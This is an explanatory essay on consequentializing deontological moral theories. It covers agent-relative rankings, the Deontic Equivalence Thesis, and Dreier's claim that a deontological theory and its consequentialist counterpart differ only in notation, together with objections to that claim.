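# Consequentialist and Deontological Theories That Agree on Every Verdict: Deontic Equivalence and Explanatory Difference

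## How a deontological theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes

Two moral theories can agree that an act is right but disagree about what makes it right. Suppose Abe has promised to drive a friend to the airport, and on the morning of the flight his employer offers him an extra shift worth a day's pay. He turns it down and drives his friend. A deontologist, who thinks duties can bind us even when breaking them would lead to better results, will say this is right because Abe promised. A consequentialist can also call it right, by ranking the outcome in which Abe keeps his promise above the one in which he breaks it and earns the money.

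Since the early 1990s, a number of philosophers have argued that the agreement over Abe's drive can extend to every possible act. On their view, for each plausible deontological theory, someone can build a consequentialist theory on which exactly the same acts are right and wrong, even though textbooks usually present the two camps as opponents. Philosophers call this *consequentializing*, and its practitioners disagree about what it achieves. The two theories may be one theory in two notations, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, or they may be rival theories that explain the same verdicts differently. Settling that requires knowing how the construction works and how much agreement it produces.

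A *deontic verdict* is a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permissible, obligatory or beyond duty. *Act-consequentialism* is the view that an act is right because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. By itself, this view yields no verdicts, because it doesn't specify what makes one outcome rank above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the balance of pleasure over pain for everybody, while ethical egoism ranks them by what is good for the agent. Both are versions of act-consequentialism, but they often give different verdicts.

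The same entry also describes the opposite situation, in which two theories give the same verdicts but different explanations. On the first theory, an act is right if it accords with God's will, and God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. This theory can be replaced with an act-consequentialist one that ranks any outcome in which the agent violates no commandment above any outcome in which the agent violates one. Lying and murder are wrong on both theories, but the theories differ about the *right-maker*, the feature of an act that, according to a theory, makes it right. The first theory's right-maker is accordance with God's will, while the second's is the place of the act's outcome in a ranking.

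Deontological theories are awkward to restate as rankings of outcomes because they include *constraints*, which prohibit a type of act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same type. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, gives a standard example in which the only way to stop other people from killing two innocents is to kill a random innocent person yourself. Common sense forbids this. A consequentialist who merely counts killings as bad will want as few of them as possible, and so will favor the killing that the constraint forbids.

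### Counting the act as part of its outcome

The method for restating deontological theories as rankings of outcomes goes back to James Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993). The idea is to take the features of an act that the deontological theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences", a phrase quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011). If a theory forbids breaking promises, the fact that someone has broken a promise becomes a bad consequence. In the general version given in Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), whatever affects an act's deontic status in the original theory (the *target*) affects the ranking of outcomes in the new one (the *counterpart*).

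The obvious objection is that a broken promise isn't a consequence of breaking it. If the consequences of an act are the events it causes, then a lie that nobody discovers and that hurts nobody has no bad consequences to include in a ranking. An early reply, from Andrew Oldenquist in 1966, was to divide events more finely, so that the lie becomes an effect of speaking in a certain way, and the speaking an effect of certain intentions and bodily movements. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, thinks this amounts to redefining the word "consequence", which does seem a serious drawback. Consequentializers now mostly take a simpler approach. In Dreier's example, my having told a lie is a consequence of my lying, though what he calls a constitutive consequence rather than a causal one.

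In the broad sense used in this literature, the *outcome* of an act is everything that would be the case if the agent did it, including the fact that the agent did it. Brown identifies the outcome with an entire possible world, so that choosing between acts is choosing between worlds. A consequentialist could use a narrower definition. *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable* presents both the whole-world reading and one that counts only the world's future state.

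The broad reading has precedents in G. E. Moore and John Broome. Moore wrote in 1942 that the total consequences of an act include whatever is the case afterwards and would not have been the case without it. On this definition, the consequences of a lie include the fact that someone has lied. Broome argued in 1991 that one consequence of any act is that somebody has done it, so the badness of breaking a promise also counts as a bad feature of the consequences.

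Suppose that breaking a promise would produce exactly as much happiness as keeping it. A utilitarian would then consider either act permissible. But if the breach itself counts as minus 1, keeping the promise has the better outcome. This gives a consequentialist version of the ordinary belief that we ought to keep our promises even when nothing else depends on it, though it is not enough to account for constraints.

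### A separate ranking for each agent

A standard case shows why. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will each break one of theirs, but if he breaks it, they will keep theirs. The promises matter equally, and nothing else is at stake. A deontologist who accepts a constraint against promise-breaking concludes that Abe must keep his promise.

Counting breaches neutrally, at minus 1 each whoever commits them, reverses the verdict. Keeping his promise scores minus 2 and breaking it scores minus 1, so Abe ought to break it. Raising the penalty to minus 100 per breach makes the totals minus 200 and minus 100, and Abe still ought to break his promise, because the higher penalty applies to the breaches under both options.

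A single ranking that applies to everybody cannot capture the constraint by making one person's breach worse than other people's. Suppose Abe's breach scores minus 3 and anyone else's scores minus 1. This gives the right verdict for Abe but the wrong one for Bert and Carl. If they could stop Abe's breach by each breaking a promise of their own, the total would be minus 2 instead of minus 3, so they would have to do it, which nobody who believes in the constraint accepts. Mark Schroeder (2007) shows the same problem in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, using three would-be murderers named Franz, Hans and Jens. If Franz's murders are worse than those of Hans and Jens put together, then Hans and Jens ought both to commit murder if that would stop Franz from committing one. Abe, Bert and Carl are all under the same prohibition, so the ranking would have to put Abe's breach below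 Bert's and Carl's combined, Bert's below Abe's and Carl's, and Carl's below Abe's and Bert's. No single ranking can do all three.

The solution is to give each agent their own ranking of outcomes, called an *agent-relative ranking*, instead of looking for a single ranking. The idea comes largely from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who set it out in 1982. As Regan (1983) explains in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, a consequence-based morality gives each agent a function of states of affairs to maximize. The morality is neutral if every agent gets the same function, and relative if different agents get different ones.

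Here the function can be very simple. For any agent, it adds up minus 3 for each promise that the agent breaks and minus 1 for each promise that somebody else breaks. The formula is the same for everyone, but the totals differ because the same breach counts as minus 3 for the agent who commits it and minus 1 for everyone else.

| Ranking | Abe keeps; Bert and Carl break | Abe breaks; Bert and Carl keep |
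|---|---|---|
| Neutral (every breach −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Abe's (own −3, others' −1) | −2 | −3 |
| Bert's (own −3, others' −1) | −4 | −1 |

Abe's ranking scores keeping his promise at minus 2 and breaking it at minus 3. He therefore keeps it, as the deontologist says he should, because doing so brings about the outcome that ranks highest for him. If Bert had to choose instead, the same formula would rank keeping his own promise highest, so he would keep it.

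In the table, Bert ranks the outcome in which Abe breaks his word as better. But on this kind of theory the rightness of an act depends on the ranking of the person who does it, so Bert's ranking doesn't determine what Abe should do. Regan objects that, on one reading of Sen, Bert would have to say that Abe acted rightly but produced worse consequences, and could explain why the act was right only by appealing to an evaluation he rejects. That may well be a serious fault in the theory's explanation of rightness, but the two theories still agree on every verdict. Regan also grants that a morality which gives different agents different functions to maximize is perfectly coherent.

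An outcome can rank high relative to Abe without being good *for* Abe, since keeping the promise to his friend cost him a day's pay. It is also debatable whether these rankings have anything to do with goodness. Sen offered an analogy with Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, with both judgments objectively correct. Regan replies that we know exactly why the mountain looks different from the two places, since different light reaches the eye, but that nothing similar explains how a child's broken leg could be worse from the father's position than from a neighbour's. Mark Schroeder argues that if "good-relative-to" is merely a name for whatever relation makes the theory work, one might as well call it "orange-relative-to". He still accepts that the device has the right formal structure to accommodate constraints. That structure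 is enough to copy a deontological theory's verdicts.

### How heavy the weight has to be

The figure of minus 3 fits the case it was chosen for, but not every case. If Abe's single breach would prevent *n* breaches by other people, his ranking scores keeping his promise at minus *n* and breaking it at minus 3. So he must keep it when *n* is 2, may do either when *n* is 3 because the outcomes tie, and must break it when *n* is 4 or more.

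Some deontologists hold that constraints give way when enough is at stake. Mark Schroeder, for instance, allows that Franz might have to commit murder to prevent a million murders. To restate a theory with such a threshold, the consequentializer uses a finite weight and sets it to match the threshold.

An absolute constraint never gives way, so it can't be represented by giving finite weight to the agent's own broken promises. Enough broken promises by other people would outweigh them. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the usual remedy for an absolute ban on lying, which is that each agent assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies.

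Whether an infinite weight gives the right verdicts depends partly on whether the ranking is neutral or relative to the agent. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, considers a neutral ranking on which every intentional killing is infinitely bad, no matter who does it. Killing one person to prevent two killings then ties with refusing to kill, so the agent may do either, and a million killings are no worse than one. Putting the infinite weight in Abe's own ranking instead gives the right verdict in his conflict with Bert and Carl. But it would still produce a tie if Abe had to break either one or two of his own promises, since twice infinity is no bigger than infinity.

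Dreier's 1993 wording avoids this. He gives the forbidden act a "lexically prior" weight, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Abe ranks outcomes by how many promises he himself breaks, and considers other people's broken promises only to break ties. If he keeps his promise, he breaks none and others break two; if he breaks it, he breaks one and others break none. Keeping his promise therefore ranks higher, and would do so however many promises the others broke.

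The ranking needs one more adjustment for Abe's own future. In a case from Hammerton, someone has promised César something due now and has promised Asha and Beth things due next week, but through bad luck cannot keep all three promises. If Abe is in that position and we return to his original weights, each of his own breaches scores minus 3. Keeping his promise to César now means two breaches later, for a total of minus 6, while breaking it scores minus 3. So by Abe's ranking, he ought to break today's promise in order to keep the other two.

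Some deontologists would accept that. Others think the prohibition applies to what Abe is doing now, so he may not break a promise today to spare himself two breaches next week, just as he may not break it to spare Bert and Carl theirs. To match the second view, the ranking has to be relative to a time as well as to an agent. Let Abe's breach today count minus 3, and every other breach, including his own on other days, minus 1. Keeping the promise to César then scores minus 2 and breaking it scores minus 3, so he should keep it.

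When next week arrives, the breaches against Asha and Beth will be the present ones and count minus 3 each, while a past breach against César would have counted only minus 1, so Abe's ranking will then favour the outcome he was right to reject. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because they belong to different times. But S. Andrew Schroeder points out that a non-consequentialist could reasonably find values like these hard to believe, even while accepting every verdict they generate.

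### What it takes to agree on every verdict

Agreement on a few cases, even central ones, is cheap. Hammerton imagines Sylvia, who has hailed the last taxi to get to a friend's birthday party as she promised. Two strangers need the same taxi to keep promises of their own, in the opposite direction. He then lists four rules that all require Sylvia to take the taxi:

- never break a promise;
- never break a promise when you are able to keep it;
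- break as few promises as you can over time;
- at each moment, break as few promises as you can at that moment.

Suppose instead that Sylvia's promises to Asha, Beth and César are all due at once, and she can keep either César's alone or the other two. Under the flat prohibition, whatever she does is wrong. On Hammerton's reading of "able", the rule about ability gives no verdict, because she cannot keep all three. Both of the minimizing rules require her to break her promise to César. If César's promise is due today and the others next week, the two minimizing rules also give different verdicts. If nobody ever made conflicting promises, nobody could tell which of these rules a person was following.

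Two theories agree on every verdict only if they agree about every possible case, including those that will never arise. Brown defines a theory's *deontic output* as the set of all propositions it entails about the rightness or wrongness of actions. Two theories are *deontically equivalent* if they have the same deontic output. In his formal model, a case consists of an agent and a set of worlds that the agent can bring about, and a theory assigns to each case the options that are right for that agent. Equivalent theories assign the same options in every case.

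Even this leaves something out if the target theory sorts acts into more categories than right and wrong. Two theories might both permit Abe to give a stranger his last aspirin, but only one might class the gift as *supererogatory*, or beyond duty. A single ranking cannot easily represent that category. If giving the aspirin away ranks above taking it himself, and an act is right only when no alternative ranks higher, then taking it is wrong and giving it away is Abe's duty.

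The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how consequentializers have accommodated such choices by using two rankings. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose the aspirin would relieve 5 units of pain for Abe or 2 for the stranger. Taking it is better overall, but giving it away is better for people other than Abe, so he may do either. The rankings have to be adjusted to produce the intended verdicts, though. Suppose Abe has two tablets that would relieve 4 units of his own pain or 4 units for each of two strangers. Giving them away now ranks higher both overall (8 against 4) and for others (8 against 0), so this method makes it wrong for him to treat his own pain, which most people would think he may do. One published repair multiplies the agent's own welfare by ten in the first ranking, so that keeping the tablets scores 40 there against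 8 and both acts are permissible again. The entry acknowledges that the choice of ten looks arbitrary.

The *Deontic Equivalence Thesis* is that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts in every possible world. In Portmore's 2011 version, which Baumann quotes, any non-consequentialist theory that is even slightly plausible has a consequentialist counterpart "deontically equivalent to it". Dreier, also in 2011, calls it the Extensional Equivalence Thesis and writes that a moral view and its counterpart "agree on the deontic status of every act". Portmore's earlier version, which Sachs (2008) reproduces in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, is the most explicit of the three because it refers to every possible world and includes "supererogatory" among the verdicts that have to match.

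According to the thesis, each plausible theory has its own consequentialist counterpart, with its own ranking of outcomes, so Kantian and natural rights theories would have different counterparts. The thesis covers only plausible theories, but Baumann notes that it stops being interesting if consequentializers dismiss too many theories as implausible.

The main reason to believe that a suitable ranking will always exist is a shortcut that Portmore named the *Footian Procedure*, after Philippa Foot. Instead of searching for weights, one ranks the outcomes of the acts that the target theory permits in a given situation above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. The deontologist permits Abe to keep his promise and forbids him to break it, so the world in which he keeps it ranks higher. Where the procedure can be carried out for every possible situation, agreement follows automatically, because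 the ranking is derived from the verdicts. The minus 3 in Abe's ranking was hardly more independent of the verdicts, since its only support so far is that it gives the answer the deontologist had already reached.

That is enough for a thesis about verdicts. It leaves open what makes an act right, and whether verdicts are all that matters in a moral theory, as Dreier goes on to claim. The recipe may not work for every theory. Brown argues that no ranking can reproduce genuine moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A theory on which A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A also won't fit any ranking that must have a consistent order. We can assume from here on that the recipe succeeds, because only then does the question arise whether a theory and its counterpart are really two theories.

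## Dreier's argument that the two theories differ only in wording

Dreier's answer is that they are one theory written in two ways. He defends it in a 2011 chapter, *In Defense of Consequentializing*, and in outline the argument has only two premises:

1. Every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every possible act.
2. Nothing matters in a moral theory except its verdicts.
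3. So a plausible non-consequentialist theory and its counterpart are *notational variants*, two statements of one theory that differ only in wording.

The first premise is the Deontic Equivalence Thesis. The second, which Dreier calls the *Extensionality Thesis*, is that "nothing but extension matters in a moral view". A theory's extension is its full set of verdicts on every possible act, so the thesis is that nothing else about the theory matters. If both premises are true, the deontologist who tells Abe to keep his promise and the consequentialist who has built a ranking to match have nothing to argue about.

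The conclusion follows, but the second premise looks false, since we usually expect a moral theory to explain why acts are right as well as identify which ones are. S. Andrew Schroeder gives the example of a Kantian who thinks an act is right because it respects people as ends in themselves, and a consequentialist who thinks the same act is right because it maximizes the good. According to Baumann in *Going Algorithmic*, Dreier grants that most people find the Extensionality Thesis even harder to believe than the equivalence thesis. So he needs to show that the apparent disagreement about explanation is only a difference in vocabulary.

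### Degrees, equality and active ingredients

The usual comparison is with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 turns any Celsius reading into a Fahrenheit one, and no observation could favor one scale over the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit" both refer to the average kinetic energy of the molecules in boiling water. On Dreier's view, "has an outcome that outranks every alternative" and "is necessary to show proper respect for humanity" could likewise both refer to whatever makes an act one we ought to do.

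The temperature comparison explains what it would be for two theories to be the same, but it gives us little reason to think that they are. We know from physics that the two readings measure one quantity, but it is still in dispute whether the two moral descriptions describe one right-maker. Portmore, whom Baumann credits with the example, uses it to describe Dreier's conclusion, which he then rejects.

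Dreier has a better example of his own. John Rawls held that equality helps make it right to bring about an outcome but doesn't make the outcome good. Imagine somebody with this view talking to somebody who accepts its consequentialist counterpart, on which equality is a good feature of outcomes. A government can adopt a tax plan that leaves two citizens with 50 each, or one that leaves them with 30 and 80. Both people favor the first plan because it is more equal, even though the second has a total of 110 instead of 100. Suppose they would also both switch to the second plan if its total rose above 120. They then give the same features the same weight, and differ only in that one of them calls equality "good" and the other refuses to. Dreier thinks they would quickly realize that they had "only a notational difference", and this seems right.

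When Portmore objected that theories with the same verdicts can still explain them differently, Dreier replied along the same lines. He argued that labeling a feature "good" matters no more than labeling a difference in temperature a "degree". In his view, only the "active ingredients" matter, meaning the features of an outcome that help determine how the agent should act, so two theories with the same active ingredients differ only in wording.

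Jussi Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, agrees with Dreier here. He considers a common-sense theory that gives the same verdicts as a consequentialist theory about which acts are right, but different verdicts about which things are good. Such a theory would have to separate what is good both from which acts are right and from what makes them right. Suikkanen doesn't think that applying "good" to things with no direct connection to action makes the theory importantly different from its consequentialist counterpart.

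But the tax plans are an easy case for Dreier, because the two people already agree that equality is what counts, whereas the Kantian and the consequentialist seem to disagree about what counts. As Schroeder reconstructs it, the Rawlsian example supports the principle that two theories are equivalent if they have the same verdicts and the same internal structure. The Extensionality Thesis requires only the same verdicts. To get from that principle to the thesis, Dreier has to argue that every plausible theory, whatever words its supporters use, has a structure that can fairly be called consequentialist.

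### What Dreier takes from Foot

For this he turns to *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, a 1985 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot asked why consequentialism is so hard to give up, even for people who reject what it requires. She answered that we are drawn to the simple thought that nobody could be right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. Once we accept that, a deontologist who forbids the act with the best outcome looks perverse.

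Foot tried to dispel consequentialism's appeal by questioning whether we know what "the best outcome" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she argued that we understand it only as the one that benevolence most favors among the outcomes of acts that justice permits. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. On Foot's view, the killing is excluded from the comparison because it is unjust, so a surgeon who refuses does not pass up the best outcome in any sense.

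Dreier uses the idea differently, and admits that Foot might not accept his version of it. He takes from her the claim that certain moral theories create the notion of a good state of affairs, so we don't bring it to moral theory from outside. Insofar as we have some notion of a good outcome beforehand, he thinks it is "too weak and thin" to be separated from our idea of which outcome we should choose. Schroeder sums this up as the claim that the goodness of an outcome just is its choice-worthiness.

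In Abe's case, the consequentialist says that the outcome in which he keeps his promise is better, relative to him, than the one in which he breaks it. If "better" means only "more worthy of being chosen", this adds nothing to the verdict that Abe should keep his promise. The deontologist already accepts that verdict, and so has no reason to reject the ranking. We can likewise describe any theory about what people should choose as requiring them to bring about the best outcome, because "the best outcome" now means the one they should choose.

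A. C. Ewing made a stronger claim in 1939, when he proposed that "the good" means what ought to be brought into existence, other things being equal. If Ewing is right, anyone who says it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome is misusing the word "best", which seems too quick a way to defeat a deontologist. Dreier allows that "good outcome" may have some content of its own, but not enough to conflict with our judgments about what to do.

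Dreier doesn't prove this. Schroeder points out that Dreier calls his own view a "suspicion" and a "hunch", and suggests reading it as a challenge to the deontologist to explain what a good outcome could be, if it isn't just one that we should choose. This seems the fairest reading, and it means that a deontologist can answer Dreier with a single convincing example.

Even if the challenge went unanswered, it would settle only disputes about goodness. A Kantian and a contractualist who agree on every verdict may never mention good outcomes and still disagree about whether respect or reasonable agreement makes acts right. Dreier thinks the consequentializer can restate such explanations too, but Foot's idea doesn't establish this further proposal.

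### Two other conclusions from the same recipe

Other philosophers have used the same recipe to reach conclusions that people easily confuse with Dreier's. Jennie Louise concluded in 2004 that "we are now all under the consequentialist umbrella", and that the remaining question is whether to value outcomes neutrally or relative to the agent. Martin Peterson wrote in 2010 that if every theory can be represented in this way, the divide between duty ethics and utilitarianism is no greater than the divide between utilitarians who count pleasure and those who count satisfied preferences. On this view, deontologists have been consequentialists without realizing it.

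Brown objects to this with an analogy. Suppose you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and he builds an exact replica of it and paints that blue instead. Your house is still red. In the same way, constructing a consequentialist theory that matches Kant's verdicts leaves Kant's theory unchanged. Louise's conclusion needs a further premise connecting the copy to the original, and Baumann complains that those who draw this conclusion give very little argument for one.

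In 1993 Dreier suggested, in terms similar to Louise's, that "every moral view is consequentialist" and that common-sense moralists try to maximize the good as much as anyone. By 2011 he had added the missing premise, the Extensionality Thesis, which lets him answer Brown. If only a theory's verdicts matter, the painter never built a second house, and the two theories are like descriptions of one house in English and in French.

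This also makes Dreier's conclusion symmetrical, unlike Louise's. He has no objection to using the recipe in reverse to restate consequentialist theories as deontological ones, so he can call every plausible theory a form of deontology as readily as a form of consequentialism. Portmore objected in 2007 that similar recipes would also make us all Kantians and contractualists at the same time, which is absurd if these are rival theories. That is a good objection to the umbrella. But as Baumann notes, Portmore later conceded that this would not be absurd if the theories were notational variants. In the same way, a summer day can be both 30 degrees Celsius and 86 degrees Fahrenheit.

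Brown draws a different conclusion from the recipe. If every moral theory could be restated as a form of consequentialism, then consequentialism would be *empty*, because it would rule nothing out, just as a political party that admits members of every opinion has no program of its own. This charge applies to consequentialism as a family of theories. Any particular member of the family, such as Bentham's utilitarianism or the theory that uses Abe's ranking, still forbids some acts and permits others. Brown himself thinks that consequentialism escapes the charge, because some theories cannot be restated this way.

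Dreier is closer to this second conclusion than to the first. He calls the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories a "shallow matter of book-keeping", so he can hardly insist that the word "consequentialist" marks anything substantial. Brown treats emptiness as a threat to consequentialism, but Dreier thinks neither label was very informative. The differences he takes seriously cut across the two camps. One is whether a theory's ranking varies from agent to agent. He suggests that another may be whether an act has its consequences by causing them or by constituting them, as my lying constitutes the fact that someone has lied.

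Baumann thinks the umbrella and the emptiness charge both make the mistake of treating a theory as only a way of labeling acts "right" or "wrong". Even if consequentialism could match every set of verdicts, it would still explain them in one distinctive way, so it wouldn't be empty, and people who explain the verdicts differently wouldn't be consequentialists. Dreier treats theories in the same way, but he at least gives a reason for it. If that reason fails, his conclusion is no better supported than the other two.

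### Goodness as one of two considerations

A deontologist can answer Dreier's challenge by giving the notion of a good outcome a role other than guiding choice. Schroeder sees two such roles. The first, which he mentions but doesn't develop, is that goodness might govern attitudes such as desire, hope and regret. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards five hikers and might bounce onto another path, where it would kill one. Many deontologists would hope for the bounce but insist that nobody may throw the lone hiker in front of the boulder to stop it. What they think it right to hope for seems to differ from what they think it right to choose.

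Dreier can reply that an act is part of its outcome, so an outcome in which a boulder happens to kill one person differs from one in which somebody kills that person to save five. The deontologist can rank the first above the death of the five and the second below it. Nothing so far shows that there is a single outcome we should hope for but should not choose.

Schroeder puts more weight on the second way, which holds that goodness contributes to choice-worthiness but isn't all there is to it. Many deontologists already believe this. They think we have a general duty to promote the good, and that constraints limit how we may do so. A worse outcome can then be more choice-worthy if the only way to reach the better one is to break a constraint.

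Dreier will ask why the deontologist reserves the word "good" for one of the two considerations, just as he asked the Rawlsian why equality didn't deserve it. Schroeder answers with a theory that Robert Nozick described in 1974. Under this theory, we should maximize the total happiness of all living beings, subject to strict side constraints on what we may do to humans. We may sacrifice an animal when the benefits to others are greater than its loss, but we may never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Schroeder admits that this oversimplifies what deontologists believe, but its simplicity makes the point easier to see.

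The first part of Nozick's theory rests on happiness, and the second rests on the rationality and separateness of persons. Happiness comes in degrees, so it ranks acts finely from worst to best, and a gain to one being can make up for a loss to another. A constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden.

Suppose that one of the constraints forbids treating children against their parents' wishes, and that a doctor wants to protect a village from a disease. The table below lists her options with made-up happiness totals. In the last column, every act that respects the constraint ranks above every act that breaks it, and the acts within each group are ordered by happiness. According to Schroeder, Paul McNamara's system of deontic logic would rank the acts this way on a simple theory of this kind.

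| Act | Happiness | Breaks the constraint? | Place in the single ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade as many parents as possible | 60 | No | 1st |
| Do nothing | 20 | No | 2nd |
| Secretly vaccinate every child | 100 | Yes | 3rd |
| Secretly vaccinate half the children | 50 | Yes | 4th |

Under both the two-part theory and the single ranking, the doctor should persuade the parents. But a supporter of the two-part theory can add that secretly vaccinating everyone would have been better, though still wrong. If a better outcome is simply a more choice-worthy one, this remark is a contradiction. It doesn't sound like one, and many people say similar things about Robin Hood.

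Schroeder argues that a constraint can be binary even if it permits killing to avert a catastrophe. Most deontologists would permit such a killing, which might suggest that few real constraints are binary and that most have a strength we can weigh against happiness. Schroeder borrows a reply from Frances Kamm, who suggests writing the limit into the constraint itself. Someone who thinks that we may kill only to save at least 50 people can accept an absolute ban on killing to save fewer than 50. This ban has an exception, but it still divides acts into two groups.

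Dreier's best answer, I think we can say on his behalf, would be that the doctor's case is the tax plans over again.

Supporters of the two-part theory and of the single ranking agree that only happiness and the constraint count, and that the constraint comes first. The single ranking keeps both the graded part and the binary part. When the deontologist says that secret vaccination would have been "better", she means that it would have produced more happiness, which the consequentialist accepts. She may have a sensible reason for keeping the word "good" for happiness alone, but that is still a choice about wording. Schroeder acknowledges that her notion of goodness comes from her theory, and Dreier could add that he and Foot said the same about good outcomes in the first place.

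This answer is weaker than it seems, because it relies on ingredients that both sides recognize but that the verdicts alone don't reveal. In the single ranking, secretly vaccinating every child ranks just below doing nothing, as if the two were similar failings. Schroeder thinks that acts which are better but wrong may form their own moral category, calling for different responses from the people affected and perhaps for different treatment in theories of punishment and forgiveness. McNamara has noted that one can recover such categories from the two original orderings. But if we need those orderings to recover them, then something in a moral theory matters besides its verdicts.

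Dreier could still deny that it matters. Schroeder wonders whether he might do so by appealing to a general skepticism about ethics, on which there are verdicts about what to do but no further facts about moral structure for theories to get right or wrong. Dreier expresses some agnosticism of this kind towards the end of his chapter. Such a view would support the Extensionality Thesis, but it is much more controversial than any claim about the word "good", and Dreier doesn't argue for it at length.

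### Agreeing about outcomes and disagreeing about what to do

Shyam Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, raises a different objection to Dreier. Nozick's theory adds a second consideration alongside the value of outcomes. Nair instead considers theorists who care only about the value of outcomes and agree on the value of every outcome, but still disagree about what people ought to do.

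The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates his objection with a case from Frank Jackson. If you raise both arms, wonderful things will happen. If you raise only your left arm, dreadful things will happen. If you raise only your right arm, or neither, things will be OK. You can do any of these, but you know that if you raise your left arm, you won't raise your right. Should you raise your left arm?

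*Actualists* judge an act by what would happen if you did it. If you raised your left arm, you would leave the right one down and dreadful things would follow, so actualists say you ought not to raise the left one. *Possibilists* judge an act by the best way you could carry it out. The best thing you can do is raise both arms, which requires raising the left one, so possibilists say you ought to raise it. Both sides agree that wonderful is better than OK and OK is better than dreadful.

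Nair's own example, which he takes from Michael Zimmerman, is less artificial. A man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. The best outcome is that he accepts and behaves well, the worst is that he accepts and behaves badly, and declining is somewhere in between. He could behave well, but if he accepts he won't. Again, both sides agree about which outcomes are better, but an actualist thinks he ought not to accept and a possibilist thinks he ought to.

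This is awkward for Dreier because he thinks the important differences between moral theories are about what makes outcomes better or worse. To describe possibilism in those terms, he has to restate it as ordinary consequentialism with an unusual ranking of outcomes. On the ordinary version that Nair discusses, you ought to do something if and only if the outcome of doing it is better than the outcome of not doing it. Raising your left arm has a dreadful outcome, and not raising it has an OK one. So for "you ought to raise your left arm" to be true, the dreadful outcome has to rank above the OK one.

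No possibilist believes that. Saying that "better" only means "more choice-worthy" doesn't help either, because a possibilist who had to choose between a dreadful outcome and an OK one would choose the OK one.

Nair traces the trouble to a principle that the restated theory would need, which he calls *Value Non-Splintering*. According to this principle, if some outcome in which you do an act is better than a given outcome in which you don't, then every outcome in which you do the act is better than that outcome. This is plainly false of ordinary acts. For example, not reading may be worse than reading a very good book but better than reading a very bad one. Attributing the principle to possibilists would be uncharitable, since we can take them at their word that they accept the usual ranking of outcomes and connect it to obligation in a different way.

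Dreier would first reply that actualists and possibilists give different verdicts, so the Extensionality Thesis, which is about theories that agree on every verdict, doesn't imply that these two are the same. This is correct, so the arms case doesn't directly refute the second premise. But it casts some doubt on Dreier's reason for that premise, which is that the notions of the best outcome and of what we ought to do are too closely tied to diverge.

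He could also restrict the tie to complete courses of action. Jackson's case has four: raising both arms, only the left, only the right, or neither. Actualists and possibilists agree that you ought to raise both, which is also the option with the best outcome. They disagree only about "raising your left arm", which is part of two of the four. This reply fits Suikkanen's definition of consequentialism as a family of theories that rank an agent's mutually exclusive options. Raising your left arm doesn't exclude raising both, so it wouldn't be ranked as a separate option.

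The restriction ensures that the right choice is the one with the best outcome, but it leaves out some questions that people need answered. The man with the invitation has to reply now, and he will behave well or badly later. Telling him that the best complete course is to accept and behave doesn't help him much in deciding whether to accept. Nair allows that Dreier may not have meant his remarks to cover cases like these. If so, the cases count against extending Dreier's idea, not against the idea itself.

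### Why the counterpart can't be both the same and more attractive

If Dreier is right that the two theories are the same, it is puzzling why anyone would consequentialize. Schroeder distinguishes three arguments for doing so, which earlier writers tended to treat as parts of a single movement.

He calls the first the *intuitive argument*, and its best-known defender is Portmore. Many people who reject utilitarianism still see some appeal in the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, which philosophers in this debate call the *Compelling Idea*. Utilitarianism is consistent with this idea but permits terrible things, such as killing an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. Ordinary deontological theories forbid those things but give up the Compelling Idea. A consequentialist counterpart is meant to keep both the idea and the deontologist's verdicts,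 and so to be more plausible than either, provided that it gives up nothing equally compelling.

The second argument is Dreier's, which Schroeder calls the *assimilation argument*. The third, the *pragmatic argument*, is that consequentialist notation is useful even for people who think consequentialism is false. Seth Lazar, for example, restates his deontological theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to it and work out what it implies when people are uncertain about the facts. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who build models of this kind, concede that the models misrepresent or obscure the reasons a deontologist would give.

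The pragmatic argument is compatible with either of the others. Dreier needs it to justify preferring the consequentialist form, since he accepts that one could just as well write every theory in deontological form. He argues that putting all theories into one format makes it easier to see where they really differ.

Schroeder doubts that the choice of format is harmless, because even a purely notational choice can affect what people decide. His example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of population health used to compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments. When the health economist Christopher Murray decided in 1996 what the measure should include, he cited considerable evidence that most people care about how health is distributed as well as how much of it there is. But he was willing to adjust the basic measure only where there was a consensus, and he found the evidence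 on distribution too conflicting, so he left distribution out. Such a measure can include a concern for distribution, but the simplest version just adds up the totals, and that version became the default.

But the intuitive and assimilation arguments can't both succeed. Portmore concludes that the counterpart is more plausible than the deontological theory it copies. Dreier concludes that the two are the same theory, and a theory can't be more plausible than itself. If Dreier is right, one way of writing the theory could at most be easier to follow than the other, as a sum is easier to check in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. That pragmatic advantage would give nobody a reason to change their mind about what makes acts right.

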